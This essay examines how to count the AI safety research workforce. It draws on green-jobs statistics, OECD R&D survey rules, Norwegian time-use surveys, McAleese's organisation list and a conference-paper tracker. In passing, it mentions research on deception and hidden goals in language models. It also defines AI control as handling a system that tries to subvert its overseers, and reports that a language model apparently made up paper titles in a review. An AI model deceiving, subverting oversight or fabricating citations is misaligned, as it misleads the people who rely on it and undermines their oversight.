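The UK still publishes figures of this kind. Its Office for National Statistics (ONS) defines a green job as employment in an activity that helps to protect or restore the environment. Its headline figure uses an industry approach, which counts all jobs in green industries. The ONS combines existing surveys with the UK's environmental accounts to produce this figure, rather than running a new survey.

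In March 2026 the ONS estimated that the UK had 652,100 FTEs in green jobs in 2024. The largest groups were energy-efficient products, with 130,000, and waste, with 119,200, or 18% of the total. Kreutzer's point about refuse collectors would therefore apply even more strongly to the UK.

Estimates like these can change substantially after publication. ONS first estimated that there were 690,900 FTE green jobs in 2023. Its March 2026 release reports a fall of 10,800 between 2023 and 2024, which implies a revised 2023 estimate of 662,900. The downward revision of 28,000 is more than twice the fall between the two years. Comparing the original 2023 estimate with the new 2024 one would give a loss of 38,800 FTEs instead of 10,800.

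Part of the reason is that businesses correct their earlier survey answers, but the ONS also makes mistakes. The day after the release, it apologised for data-processing errors in the two previous editions, which had put wrong values for renewable energy into the 2015 total and for bioenergy into the 2021 total (ONS, 2026).

The British total is about 2.4% of all FTEs, the same percentage as in the United States in 2010. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two agencies count different work. For example, BLS included equipment that makes the electricity grid more efficient, while ONS leaves out work on decarbonising the grid for lack of a data source.

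ONS also publishes figures for what it calls green firms, which show how much the count depends on the test an organisation must pass. It ranks broad industries by greenhouse gas emissions and counts the people working in the ten lowest. That gives 12.6 million FTEs, 19 times the headline figure. Most of these people do nothing for the environment in their jobs but work in offices and other places that emit little. The equivalent in AI safety would be to count everyone at any company whose models pass a safety test.

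One reader of the AI safety count compared its 1,100 FTEs with the ONS's 690,900 FTEs in green jobs to show how small the field is. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, another reader correctly replied that most green jobs aren't research jobs. A fairer comparison would be with the number of people who do environmental R&D.

### One person's list of AI safety organisations

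McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on two online forums, updates a similar post from 2022, which estimated 400 FTEs. McAleese made one list of technical organisations and another of organisations that work on policy, governance and advocacy, estimated the FTEs at each, and added them up.

McAleese looked for organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. The head of MATS, a research fellowship, also shared data. McAleese included organisations that focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contributed significantly to it, as well as those doing related governance and advocacy. The count had no stricter written rule for inclusion.

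McAleese then visited the organisations' websites and based each estimate on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and their authors. McAleese called the final number "an intuitive guess". For large companies, McAleese also looked at research agendas and tried to include only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. For policy organisations with a broad remit, McAleese guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

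The table compares this with the BLS survey.

| Step | Green Goods and Services survey | McAleese's list |
|---|---|---|
| Finding organisations | Employer records in 333 industries, plus a special list of 13,000 establishments | Web searches, an AI research tool and data from a fellowship |
| Selecting them | Random sample of about 120,000 | Every organisation found |
| Getting the figures | Questionnaires to employers | Team pages, LinkedIn and publications |
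| Organisations that also do other work | Share of revenue or of employees | Judgement |
| Unit | Jobs | FTEs |
| Margin of error | Published for sampling error | None |

The corrected post gives 604 active technical FTEs and 500 non-technical ones. The rows of the technical table add up to 629, which includes 25 FTEs at three organisations that closed in 2024. Subtracting those gives the stated 604. The bottom line of the table still shows 645, left over from an earlier version of the post. That version put the active technical total at 620, higher mainly because it listed one organisation twice, though its rows added up to 624.

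The non-technical table has 45 rows and 489 FTEs, while the text mentions 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. McAleese may have added organisations to the spreadsheet without updating the table. None of these slips changes the total by more than about 3%, and nobody could have found them if McAleese had published only the total.

The technical field is also concentrated, at least on McAleese's numbers. The UK AI Security Institute has 50 FTEs, Anthropic 40, METR 31, Google DeepMind and Apart Research 30 each, and the interpretability company Goodfire 29. Together they have over a third of the 604. Of the 66 active organisations, 38 have five FTEs or fewer, and together these have only 128. A bad guess about one large organisation can therefore distort the total much more than overlooking a few tiny ones.

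Some of the technical organisations mainly help other people do research. The list gives 20 FTEs for MATS, 18 for the research centre Constellation, and 10 for the London Initiative for AI Safety and related programmes. Together, these 48 FTEs make up 8% of the technical total. The list doesn't show how many of them are researchers and how many are organisers who support research.

### What its readers corrected

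In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. Many people work on AI safety elsewhere, the researcher argued, especially in universities, and some do it nearly full time without using the label. Not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety either, but the researcher expected the undercount to be larger than the overcount.

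McAleese agreed, and described the number of people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. McAleese's example of someone the count misses is a researcher who divides the week between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. McAleese considered adding an "other" category for such people. This would acknowledge the gap, but the category's size would be another guess, because the websites McAleese used don't show how individual researchers divide their time.

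The CHAI researcher also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. The technical list has one group that is clearly in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. Tsinghua University isn't on it, despite its high place in ETO's ranking. McAleese's narrower definition might exclude some of Tsinghua's authors, but probably not all of them. A search in English tends to find organisations that describe themselves in English, and an AI research tool may have the same bias. McAleese asked readers to send in the names of any missing groups.

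The count also missed some organisations much closer to the AI safety field. One reader was surprised not to find Good Ancestors, Pour Demain or the Centre for Future Generations among the policy groups, and another thought that dozens of unlisted organisations did at least some work on AI safety. McAleese replied that those organisations had never come up in the search and promised to include them.

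Two researchers checked the list's figures for their own workplaces. The list gave CHAI 10 technical FTEs, but the researcher there estimated 18. It gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 non-technical FTEs, but the researcher there said the centre covered a wide range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of the work was specifically relevant to the governance of very powerful AI. A quarter would be about six FTEs. McAleese offered to lower the centre's estimate.

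Together, the two corrections would lower the total by about 11 FTEs, or 1%, but they would raise the estimate for CHAI by 80% and cut the one for the Cambridge centre by three quarters. Errors in individual rows can be large and still partly cancel out in the total. Two rows are too few to establish that they usually do, especially since people are more likely to comment when a figure looks wrong. McAleese or anyone else could test this in a week or two by picking 20 organisations from the list at random and asking each for its own figure.

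### The large AI companies

Readers were also surprised by how few people the list has at the leading AI companies. It counts 30 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic, or 85 in total. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese conceded that the estimates might be too low, because the companies were growing fast and might have many employees who work on safety only some of the time.

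Olson's Bloomberg column from March 2026 suggests a much higher number, a total of 373 for four companies according to Mentat's second-hand summary. Olson calls the staffing figures "a rough estimate" and writes that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to the same summary, the column doesn't define a safety role. The number is therefore much less reliable than a figure from the companies themselves would be.

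The summary puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those figures are part of the 373, about 170 people would be left for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. That is about two and a half times the 70 technical FTEs McAleese counts at those two companies. For OpenAI, Olson's figure is 13 times McAleese's.

Growth can't explain much of this difference. McAleese's list dates from September 2025, six months before the column, and OpenAI's safety staff would have had to grow from 15 to 200 in those six months. McAleese also lists 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but adding them only raises the three companies' total from 85 to 105.

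The difference in definitions probably matters more. McAleese looked for teams that advance technical safety research. A columnist counting "safety-oriented roles" might also include people who test models before release, write usage policies or catch users who break the rules. OpenAI presumably needs many such people because it has so many users. The tests for R&D and safety would class most of them as support staff or exclude them from the field.

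McAleese's method also works badly for companies that keep their research private. A team that publishes nothing and has no team page can be found almost only through its members' LinkedIn profiles. The true figure for research is therefore probably between 85 and 373. Replacing 85 with the roughly 370 that Olson's count implies for the same three companies would change only three of the 66 rows but raise the technical total by 47%, from 604 to about 890.

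The 3.4% average also hides large differences between companies. If xAI has three safety staff, it could double its team without visibly changing the combined share. Figures for each company would be far more useful, but the companies would have to say which teams they count.

### AI assurance in the UK

The UK government has counted the firms in a related industry, AI assurance. These firms check whether AI systems work as they should and meet legal or ethical standards, and give customers and regulators evidence of it. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK and employed 12,572 people. It classed only 84 of the firms as specialists.

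That is more than 11 times McAleese's total for the whole world. Assurance includes audits for bias, checks on compliance with data protection law, and routine testing for customers such as banks. Very little of this is likely to be R&D aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Some of it could fall under a broad definition of the field, and much of the rest would count as support.

The other 440 firms sell assurance alongside other things, so the number of jobs depends heavily on how their staff are divided between assurance and other work. BLS's revenue share would work better here than for AI safety research, because firms sell assurance. A consultancy should know how much it earned from AI audits, even if the same people also audited accounts.

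The British figure shows how a category's name can mislead. The UK has over 12,000 people working to make AI trustworthy, and the UK AI Security Institute has 75 FTEs on McAleese's two lists. A minister or a campaigner could truthfully quote either figure, but neither measures how many people in the UK do AI safety research.

### Dedicated and mixed organisations

Every count in this section, apart from ONS's figures for low-emission firms, is a version of the same sum:

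total = *N*₁*s*₁ + *N*₂*s*₂ + *N*₃*s*₃ + …

Here *N* is the number of people at an organisation and *s* is the share of their work that belongs to the field. BLS estimated *s* from revenue, while McAleese used judgement to estimate either *s* or the product *N* × *s*.

Organisation-based counts work best for organisations like METR, where *s* is close to 1 and a team page is enough to get *N* nearly right. If a tenth of METR's 31 FTEs are accountants and office managers, the error is about three FTEs. These counts also take little effort, can be repeated every year with the same list, and let outsiders check each row. McAleese's readers did so without special access, as Kreutzer did with BLS's industries.

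At a large AI company, the headcount *N* is easy to find, but the safety share *s* is very uncertain. The four companies in Olson's column have about 11,000 employees, so an error of one percentage point in their average safety share is about 110 people. That is more than the 104 FTEs McAleese lists for METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, Transluce and Goodfire combined. Researchers can't tell from a website whether the share at OpenAI is 2% or 5%, so they need someone inside the company to say who does what.

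In universities both numbers are hard to find. McAleese lists about 130 FTEs in academic groups, almost all under the name of a well-known professor or centre. A professor who started working on jailbreaks last year with two doctoral students would be easy to miss. A longer search would find some of these people, but fewer with each additional hour, because there are thousands of computer science departments and most have few or no safety researchers.

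BLS accepted a similar gap. It assigned each establishment to an industry by its main product, so a factory could earn 40% of its revenue from green goods and have none of its jobs counted if its industry was not on the list. The equivalent in AI safety might be a hospital where three people develop new ways to catch dangerous errors in diagnostic models. Nobody would list the hospital as an AI safety organisation or be able to tell from its total staff of 6,000 that these three people exist.

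## Counting by activity: hours and tasks

An R&D survey could find the three people in that hospital because the hospital would report how much research its staff do, so statisticians would not have to guess from its industry. Banks, car makers and universities all receive the same basic questions about how many people worked on R&D last year and for how much of their time. Few organisations keep records in that form, so the OECD has written detailed rules for working out the answers.

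### Whom to count

The OECD classifies people as R&D personnel by what they do. Running experiments, managing a project and writing up its results all qualify. Handling the project's budget also qualifies if the person works directly for the project, so an accountant attached to one research team counts, but one in the central finance department who pays that team's bills is only indirect support.

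Statisticians then sort R&D personnel by function. Researchers conceive or create new knowledge, technicians carry out technical tasks, normally under a researcher's supervision, and everyone else is supporting staff. The OECD warns against using job titles, degrees or seniority to classify people. This advice suits AI companies, where almost anyone who writes code can have the title "member of technical staff". An employee who plans a study of deception in language models is a researcher, and a colleague who builds the study's software to the researcher's design is a technician.

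According to the Research Council of Norway's *Science and technology indicators for Norway*, researchers and academic staff did nearly three quarters of the country's R&D work in 2022, measured in FTEs. If AI safety has a similar mix of staff, a count of researchers alone leaves out more than a quarter of the work.

AI companies also pay many outsiders. The OECD counts them as external R&D personnel if the company chose them individually and made them part of its own project. A biologist whom Anthropic hires by name to help design tests for dangerous knowledge would qualify. If a staffing agency supplies 200 people to label a model's answers, and can replace any of them without asking, the company is buying a service. It reports what it paid the agency but does not count the 200 people among its R&D staff.

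Volunteers count only if their skills are comparable to those of employees and their work is planned and essential to the project. An unpaid collaborator who runs half the experiments for a nonprofit's paper could qualify, but someone who spends a weekend trying to break a chatbot in a public contest would not.

Doctoral students matter most, because they do much of the research at universities. The OECD counts them as researchers if they receive a salary or grant for their research, whoever pays it. Students without funding may count, depending on the circumstances, but students whose research is entirely independent of the university's do not. A safety survey would have to ask explicitly about unfunded students, because otherwise some departments would include them and others would not.

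### A team of five

For one person, the FTE formula comes down to a product of fractions:

FTE = contract × share of working time spent on the research × part of the year

A contract of 1 is a full-time job. A small university group might have two full-time safety researchers, an engineer who spends 40% of their time on safety, a doctoral student who spends 50%, and a fellow who works there full time for three months.

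| Person | Contract | Safety share | Part of the year | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Researcher B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineer | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Doctoral student | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fellow | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | | 3.15 |

The group has a headcount of 5, counting everyone who took part at any time in the year, and does 3.15 FTEs of safety research. The OECD prefers a headcount on a fixed date, partly because a count over the whole year is more likely to include the same person twice. If the fellow left in August, the headcount on 31 December is 4, but the group still did 3.15 FTEs of research over the year.

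Nobody can count as more than one FTE, even someone who works 70 hours a week or holds posts at two institutions, so an organisation that reports more FTEs than people has made a mistake. The OECD recommends leaving out people who spend less than 0.1 FTE on R&D, about 20 working days a year, because many tiny contributions would inflate the headcount and make countries hard to compare.

Headcounts and FTEs can differ widely. About 97,000 people took part in R&D in Norway in 2022, according to the Research Council of Norway, and together they did about 53,600 FTEs of work, or 0.55 each. That ratio can't be used to convert McAleese's 1,100 FTEs into 2,000 people, because McAleese looked for organisations where most people work on safety full time. That count therefore misses most of the people who work on safety part time, who would lower the average.

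FTEs measure only human effort, so an experiment that an AI agent runs overnight adds to the total only the time a person spends supervising it.

### How universities estimate research time

A professor may teach, supervise a student and write a paper on the same day, but payroll records do not show how professors divide their time. Many countries therefore run time-use surveys of academics. Statisticians use the results to calculate an R&D coefficient, which is the average share of working time a group spends on research, and multiply it by the number of staff in that group.

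The OECD recommends asking researchers themselves, rather than university administrators, how they spend their time, and repeating the survey at least every five years. The survey should cover the whole academic year or combine typical weeks from term time and vacation, because a single week in October would overstate the time spent on teaching.

Norway has used such surveys since it began its R&D statistics in the 1960s. *Ingen uke er gjennomsnittlig* ("No week is average"; Gunnes and Wendt, 2025) describes the latest, which Statistics Norway sent to everyone whose main job was an academic post at a university or college. Respondents divided their time in the 2024–2025 academic year among ten categories, including research, teaching, supervision and administration. The statisticians calculate an average R&D share for each type of position, institution and field, then apply it to the staff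 numbers that institutions report every October.

Research fellows, most of them doctoral students, spent 68% of their time on R&D. Professors spent 29%, plus another 8% applying for research money. At those rates, a professor and ten doctoral students together do about 7.1 FTEs of research, of which the professor contributes 0.29. A directory that lists academic groups under the professor's name therefore gives almost no information about how much work they do unless it also gives the number of students.

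Earlier Norwegian surveys counted time spent on applications as R&D, but the 2025 survey made it a separate category, which came to 8%. Part of the fall in research time between older figures and the professors' 29% therefore comes from the new questionnaire. AI safety researchers who depend on grants also spend time on applications, so a safety survey has to specify which category that time belongs in.

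Long hours also make FTE counts depend on the method used. Norwegian professors report working between 46 and 47 hours a week, although a normal week is 37.5. Suppose a full-time professor spends 29% of 46.5 hours, or about 13.5 hours, on research. Dividing those hours by the normal week, as the OECD's definition implies, gives 0.36 FTE. Norway multiplies the share by the person's post and gets 0.29, so the first figure is almost a quarter higher for the same work. Long weeks are also common in AI companies, where two surveys could differ by that much because one asked for hours and the other for percentages.

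Coefficients work for R&D as a whole because nearly every professor does some, but they work badly for AI safety because a few people do a lot of it and most do none. If 20 of a country's 2,000 computer scientists spend half their time on safety and the rest spend none, the average share of time is 0.5%. Applying that share to every department's staff would credit each one with a little safety research and greatly understate the amount done in the few that specialise in it.

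Measuring such rare work also requires a high response rate. In the Norwegian survey, 43% of those asked replied, more than in earlier rounds. At that rate, about nine of the 20 safety researchers would answer, too few to break down by university or topic. Norway has had too few responses even for R&D as a whole. Only 24% of academics responded to the survey for 2010, not enough to calculate R&D shares in the detail the statistics required, so another institute ran a supplementary survey the following year.

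### The half-time rule

Time-use surveys are expensive, and the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) chose a simpler method when it measured green work by activity. Its survey for the process approach, *Green Technologies and Practices*, covered work that made an employer's own operations cleaner, whatever the employer produced. BLS published the results under the same title in 2012.

BLS sent questionnaires to about 35,000 workplaces across all industries except private households, and 70% responded. It asked whether, during one pay period in August 2011, they had used any of six types of green practice, such as saving energy, reducing waste or generating renewable power for their own use. It then asked how many employees spent more than half their time on such practices, and what jobs those employees did.

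About 75% of workplaces used at least one green practice, but only 854,700 jobs, or 0.7% of American employment, passed the half-time test. Even if each of those jobs was at a different workplace, more than four out of five workplaces with a green practice had nobody who did such work most of the time. The contrast was sharpest in the information industry, which includes publishing and telecommunications. There, 84% of workplaces used a green practice, but only 0.1% of jobs passed the test.

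Sommers explains that BLS chose the rule to avoid counting people whose green activities were incidental, such as office workers who put paper in the recycling bin. The rule is also easier for employers to apply, because a manager may not know whether an engineer spends 30% or 40% of the week on waste reduction but probably knows whether it is the engineer's main job.

The largest occupation in the results was janitors and cleaners, with 56,700 jobs, followed by heating and air-conditioning mechanics, with 37,300. BLS had defined involvement as researching, developing, maintaining, using or installing green technologies, or training colleagues in them. Many of the cleaners were probably counted because they used such technologies. A safety survey with the same wording could count everyone who runs a commercial filter on a chatbot's answers. A survey limited to researching and developing safeguards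 would come much closer to the R&D definition.

BLS also excluded contractors, because a contractor who installs efficient lighting sells a green service and belongs in its other survey. The two surveys partly overlap, and BLS told users not to add their results together.

### What a threshold does to the total

If ten engineers at a company each spend 40% of their time on safety, the half-time rule counts none of them, while a rule that includes anyone with any involvement counts all ten. Adding up their time gives 4 FTEs. The table compares this team with two others.

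| Team | Any involvement | More than half their time | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 40% | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Ten people at 60% | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Four people at 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first and third teams do the same amount of work, but under the half-time rule the first has no safety staff and the third has four. If the first team moves from 40% to 60%, its work increases by half, while the half-time count goes from zero to ten and the any-involvement count stays the same. A company that wanted to report rapid growth in safety staff could move ten people from 45% to 55%, which adds only one FTE of work.

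In the five-person university group, BLS's rule would count the two full-time researchers. It would exclude the engineer and also the student, whose 50% is not more than half. The fellow would count only if the survey fell within the three-month fellowship.

The choice of threshold can change the count nearly sevenfold. In May 2023, 27% of working adults in Great Britain said that some part of their job was green, but only 4% said that all or most of it was, according to the ONS. Respondents used their own idea of "green", which may partly explain why 38% of workers in Scotland said that part of their job was green, compared with 26% in England.

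A threshold is tolerable where most people spend close to 0% or 100% of their time on AI safety, as at METR. It distorts the count most where many people are in between, as in AI companies and universities, where organisation-based counts are also weakest. Surveys there should ask for shares of time, even rough ones, because an answer of "25 to 50%" gives more information than a "no" to "more than half".

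### Scoring occupations by their tasks

Economists who study green jobs often avoid surveying employers at all. They use O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks involved in each occupation and marks some of them as green. *Going Green* (2022), a study of Argentina, sets out the basic measure:

greenness = green tasks ÷ all tasks in the occupation

If 5 of an occupation's 20 tasks are green, its greenness is 0.25, and 1,000 workers in it count as 250 green jobs. *Going Green* also describes a stricter score based only on an occupation's core tasks, and a cruder score that treats each occupation as either green or not. Some occupations that O*NET classes as green have no green tasks listed, because they may benefit only indirectly from a greener economy. Workers in those occupations count as green jobs only under the cruder score.

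Vona's guide to the task-based approach, *Labour Markets and the Green Transition*, argues that unclear definitions and uncoordinated national statistics held back research on green policies and jobs. Task scores offer a common measure. Once researchers have scores for each occupation, they need only the number of people in it, which labour-force surveys already provide. *Assessing Green Job Dynamics in the EU*, by Maldonado, Vandeplas and colleagues, compares two task-based methods with one based on environmental accounts.

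The simple score gives each task equal weight, so a yearly report counts as much as a daily duty. To try to correct this for the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2022) estimated how long each task takes by combining the proportion of workers who call it relevant to their job with how often they do it. ONS estimated that green tasks took up around 7 to 8% of hours worked, about three times its industry-based figure for green jobs, which was 2.4% of FTEs. It did not turn the task estimates into a total number of green jobs.

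According to ONS, the proportion of workers who spent any time on green tasks was around 10 percentage points higher in 2019 than in 1997. The share of hours spent on green tasks also rose, but at slightly different times.

*The green employment index* (2025) reports that published estimates of green jobs range from 0.7% to 19.4% of American employment. BLS's half-time rule also gives 0.7%. In a literature review, Apostel and Barslund (2024) attribute the range to differences in concepts, measurement techniques and the kinds of employment included. Better data would not remove these differences, because researchers are measuring different things.

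A more basic weakness of the method is that it relies on occupational titles. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published Vona's guide, also published *Green Jobs. A critique of the occupational approach* (2025), which argues that relying on titles produces false positives, where ordinary jobs count as green, and false negatives, where people who contribute to the green transition do not count. BLS had given up on listing green occupations for a similar reason. Across a whole country the errors may partly cancel out, but the score gives no information about any one employer.

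For AI safety the errors would be much worse. Suppose an official database lists 20 tasks for computer research scientists, one of them about making AI systems safe, and the country has 40,000 such scientists. The task score gives 5% of 40,000, or 2,000 FTEs, while the all-or-nothing method gives 40,000. If the safety task isn't classed as a core task, the stricter score gives zero. All three results depend on how the database lists that one task, so they would be the same even if none of the scientists worked on safety.

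Searching task descriptions for keywords, as ONS did to find new green tasks, would not help much, because in most occupations "safety" means things like fire exits and protective clothing. The task-based approach could still be useful inside an AI company, where someone can list what each team does and how long it takes, though it would then be a form of time-use survey.

### Estimates by research agenda

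The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual catalogue, is the closest thing to an activity-based count of AI safety. It sorts the field by research agenda instead of employer. An agenda is a group of projects with similar aims or methods, often spread over several organisations. A typical entry from the 2025 edition, *Pragmatic interpretability*, covers research that applies simple tools for studying a model's internals to practical safety problems. The entry lists some of the people involved, three publications and an estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs.

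The estimate is plausible, but the entry does not explain it. The three publications have 47 different authors, 35 of them on a single paper about finding hidden goals in language models. If those 47 were the only people on the agenda, 30 FTEs would mean they spent an average of 64% of their time on it. More than 47 FTEs would require additional people. The author lists are not enough to tell which figure is right, because one person may have spent a year on the 35-author paper and another a week.

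The list of people is even less useful for this purpose. Its ten names include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Both are interested in how AI systems work, but neither is likely to spend most of the week on pragmatic interpretability. Only three of the ten are among the 47 authors.

By far the largest estimate in the catalogue is for "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its output. The reviewers put this at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", and say that the teams that train models after the initial stage do this work at most AI laboratories. The qualification matters because these teams teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but also to write better code and keep to the format a customer wants. Counting only the time spent on safety research would reduce 500 FTEs to 50 if the share is a tenth, or 250 if it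 is half. The difference of 200 FTEs is a third of McAleese's technical total.

Many of these hours would belong on the separate dual-purpose line, but a survey could at least replace "more than 500" with a measured number.

The reviewers call their work shallow because they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the agendas. They used only public information. People and projects can appear under several agendas, so adding the estimates would count some of them more than once. The review also contained errors. A contributor from AE Studio, one of the organisations covered, reported that titles listed for its work did not belong to real papers and seemed to have been made up by a language model. One of the links was a placeholder.

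The wrong titles show that mistakes got through the review process, though they do not prove that the staffing estimates are wrong. A reader can check a title in a minute but has no way to check an estimate such as "30–60". In both respects the catalogue is weaker than McAleese's list, where an organisation can at least look up its own row. The catalogue's advantage is that it starts from the work, so it includes teams at AI companies that McAleese's search for dedicated safety groups would exclude, and it shows roughly where the effort goes.

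### People who split their time

Staff who split their time between safety and other work are the largest unknown in any estimate of the field. Their contribution depends on how many there are and how much of their time goes to safety, and nobody has measured either.

The uncertainties in headcount and time share multiply. Suppose that between 2,000 and 8,000 people at companies and universities do some AI safety research alongside other work, and that they spend on average between 5% and 20% of their time on it. These ranges are illustrative, but neither is extreme for a field without a survey. These people would then contribute between 100 and 1,600 FTEs, a 16-fold range. By comparison, a 25% error in McAleese's total for dedicated organisations would be about 275 FTEs.

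Even a good survey would miss many of these people if it used the wrong threshold. If they each spend 5% of their time on safety research, they all fall below the OECD's minimum of 0.1 FTE. At 20%, they meet that minimum but not BLS's half-time threshold. A statistician who used the half-time rule would report that they did no safety research, even though together they might do more than everyone on McAleese's list.

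They are also the people other methods are most likely to miss. An engineer who spends one day a week on safeguards usually has no safety job title and may not think of the work as AI safety.

FTEs measure effort, not achievement, so five people who each give safety one day a week count the same as one full-time specialist. The five may well achieve less, because someone working one day a week may never build up a full-time researcher's expertise. This is a reason to publish the distribution of time alongside the total, so that readers can see whether 100 FTEs means 100 full-time specialists or 500 people working one day a week.

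### How far to trust reported hours

These methods depend on people knowing how they spend their time. Time-use researcher Robinson argues that people's own estimates are misleading, and prefers diaries in which they record their activities. Robinson says diary data cast doubt on popular claims, based on such estimates, that employees are overworked.

Academics may be especially poor at estimating their hours. Kifinfo's *Time use in academia* quotes a respondent to an earlier Norwegian survey who wrote, "I don't count hours. Being an academic is a lifestyle." That survey found differences between men and women, and Rebekka Borsch, a state secretary at the education ministry, speculated that some of them might come from how respondents estimated their hours.

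A survey's instructions also affect the hours people report. Most groups of Norwegian academics reported shorter working weeks in 2025 than in 2021. Statistics Norway's *Time use survey for academic staff at Norwegian higher education institutions* attributes this mainly to the end of the extra work caused by the pandemic and to new instructions that made it clearer that people should include only their main job. The published averages do not show how much of the fall came from each.

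Federal rules required American universities to report how staff divided their effort, to justify charging salaries to research grants. According to *A characterization and analysis of faculty activity and productivity reporting systems*, faculty and administrators repeatedly criticised these reports as inaccurate and invalid, but they became a dominant measure of academic work. There was no generally accepted way to measure what the work produced. Such records would also be hard to use for counting AI safety work, because they show which grant paid for a person's time, not whether the research was about safety.

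These criticisms are more damaging to total hours than to shares of time. If a professor who works 42 hours a week reports 46, but exaggerates every activity in proportion, the share spent on research is unaffected. Norway's method needs only the share, so this error does not affect it, but the share will be wrong if people exaggerate the part of the job they value most more than the rest.

Random errors also matter less than they seem to, because they partly cancel in the total. Suppose the ten engineers at 40% are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, the error in the total grows with the square root of the number of people, so the total of 4 FTEs is typically wrong by 0.1 × √10, or about 0.3. If all ten overstate their share by 10 points, the total is wrong by a full FTE, and asking more people does not reduce the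 error as a share of the total.

Systematic errors are therefore the main concern, and there are reasons to expect them in AI safety. People who care about safety may count more of their work as safety work, and they may also be more likely to answer the survey. If 43 of 100 researchers respond and spend an average of 40% of their time on safety, while the other 57 spend 20%, the true average is about 29%. Applying the respondents' average to everyone would overstate the total time spent on safety by about 40%.

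Asking managers instead would not solve this. Gunnes and Wendt point out that asking researchers and asking managers are quite different methods, and that the choice can affect the result. A manager knows which projects a team was assigned, but may not notice that one took twice as long as planned. If the company has promised a certain safety share, the manager also has a reason to round up.

Reported time is probably accurate enough to distinguish someone who spends 10% of their time on safety from someone who spends half, but not 20% from 25%. That would still be a great improvement for AI companies, where outside estimates for a single firm differ by a factor of 13. To make the answers more reliable, statisticians can ask people to divide all their working time among several activities, as in Norway's questionnaire, so that reporting more safety research means reporting less of something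 else. They can also ask a small random sample of respondents to keep diaries for a few weeks spread over the year, including some just before a major model release, when many people at an AI company may stop their research to test the new model. If people who estimated 40% record 30% in their diaries, the statisticians can correct the other respondents' answers accordingly.

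## Using published papers to check the count

Nobody has yet asked AI safety researchers to keep time diaries, but many of them publish papers, which anyone can count. A count of papers can't replace a count of hours, because it measures output rather than effort. Two students may write a paper in a summer, a team of forty may spend a year on another, and a year of failed experiments may produce none.

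Published papers can still show who is missing from a list of organisations. McAleese had to know of an organisation, or find it by searching, before adding its staff. A conference publishes the authors' names with every paper it accepts, whether or not they belong to a known safety group.

This check only works if the search starts from the papers. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, reports that its best methods were asking safety organisations what they had produced and taking references from review articles. A catalogue made this way will mostly contain work by people the field already knows.

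### Papers from outside the known organisations

The AI Safety Research Tracker, the dataset behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers all 55,794 papers accepted by three large conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. Its creators used a language model to sort each paper by title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class has 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. Its share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

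The creators then searched the author affiliations and acknowledgements in the safety papers for the safety organisations, fellowships and funders on the Tracker's list. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers mentioned at least one. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with an available text did. The other 804, or 84%, came from people with no visible connection to any of them.

Five out of nine is a fragile baseline, because one paper more or less would change it by 11 percentage points. But roughly a third of the safety papers from 2019–2025 as a whole had a link, so the share still halved in 2026. The list may explain part of the fall, because a new organisation counts as an outsider until someone adds it. The creators also estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 150 to only about 167.

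The Tracker counts a paper as linked if it thanks the foundation Open Philanthropy for a grant, as 120 papers do. A university group that McAleese never listed can therefore count as connected. But some of the 804 papers may come from academic groups that are on McAleese's list and not on the Tracker's. So the 84% is not the share of researchers McAleese missed, though it strongly supports the CHAI researcher's complaint that many people do safety research outside safety organisations.

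Outsiders would still have written 73% of the safety papers in 2026 even if safety were the main objective of only half of their 804 papers but of all 150 others. A sceptic could object that much of this work isn't really about safety, since interpretability and alignment training, both disputed cases, account for 1,114 of the Tracker's papers, almost half.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* raises a harsher objection. It presents a database of close to 4,000 papers and says that most of them are probably not substantive. In its view, academics write papers mainly to earn citations and good jobs, not to make catastrophe less likely. That may be true, but it bears on the value of the work, not on whether to count it. R&D statistics include mediocre research in fields like physics, so a count of safety research that follows the same methods has to include mediocre work too.

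### What three conferences leave out

The Tracker can check only part of McAleese's total. About 1% of its safety papers (26) are on policy and governance, probably because most of the policy and advocacy staff on McAleese's list don't write for machine-learning conferences.

Some technical work is also almost absent from the Tracker, which has nine papers since 2019 on control (getting useful work out of an AI system safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers). The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 22 outputs on control for a single year, because it also covers preprints and blog posts. The Tracker's creators acknowledge that preprints, blog posts, reports and workshop papers make up a large part of the field. The conferences also reject 70 to 80% of submissions, and a rejected paper may have taken as much work as an accepted one.

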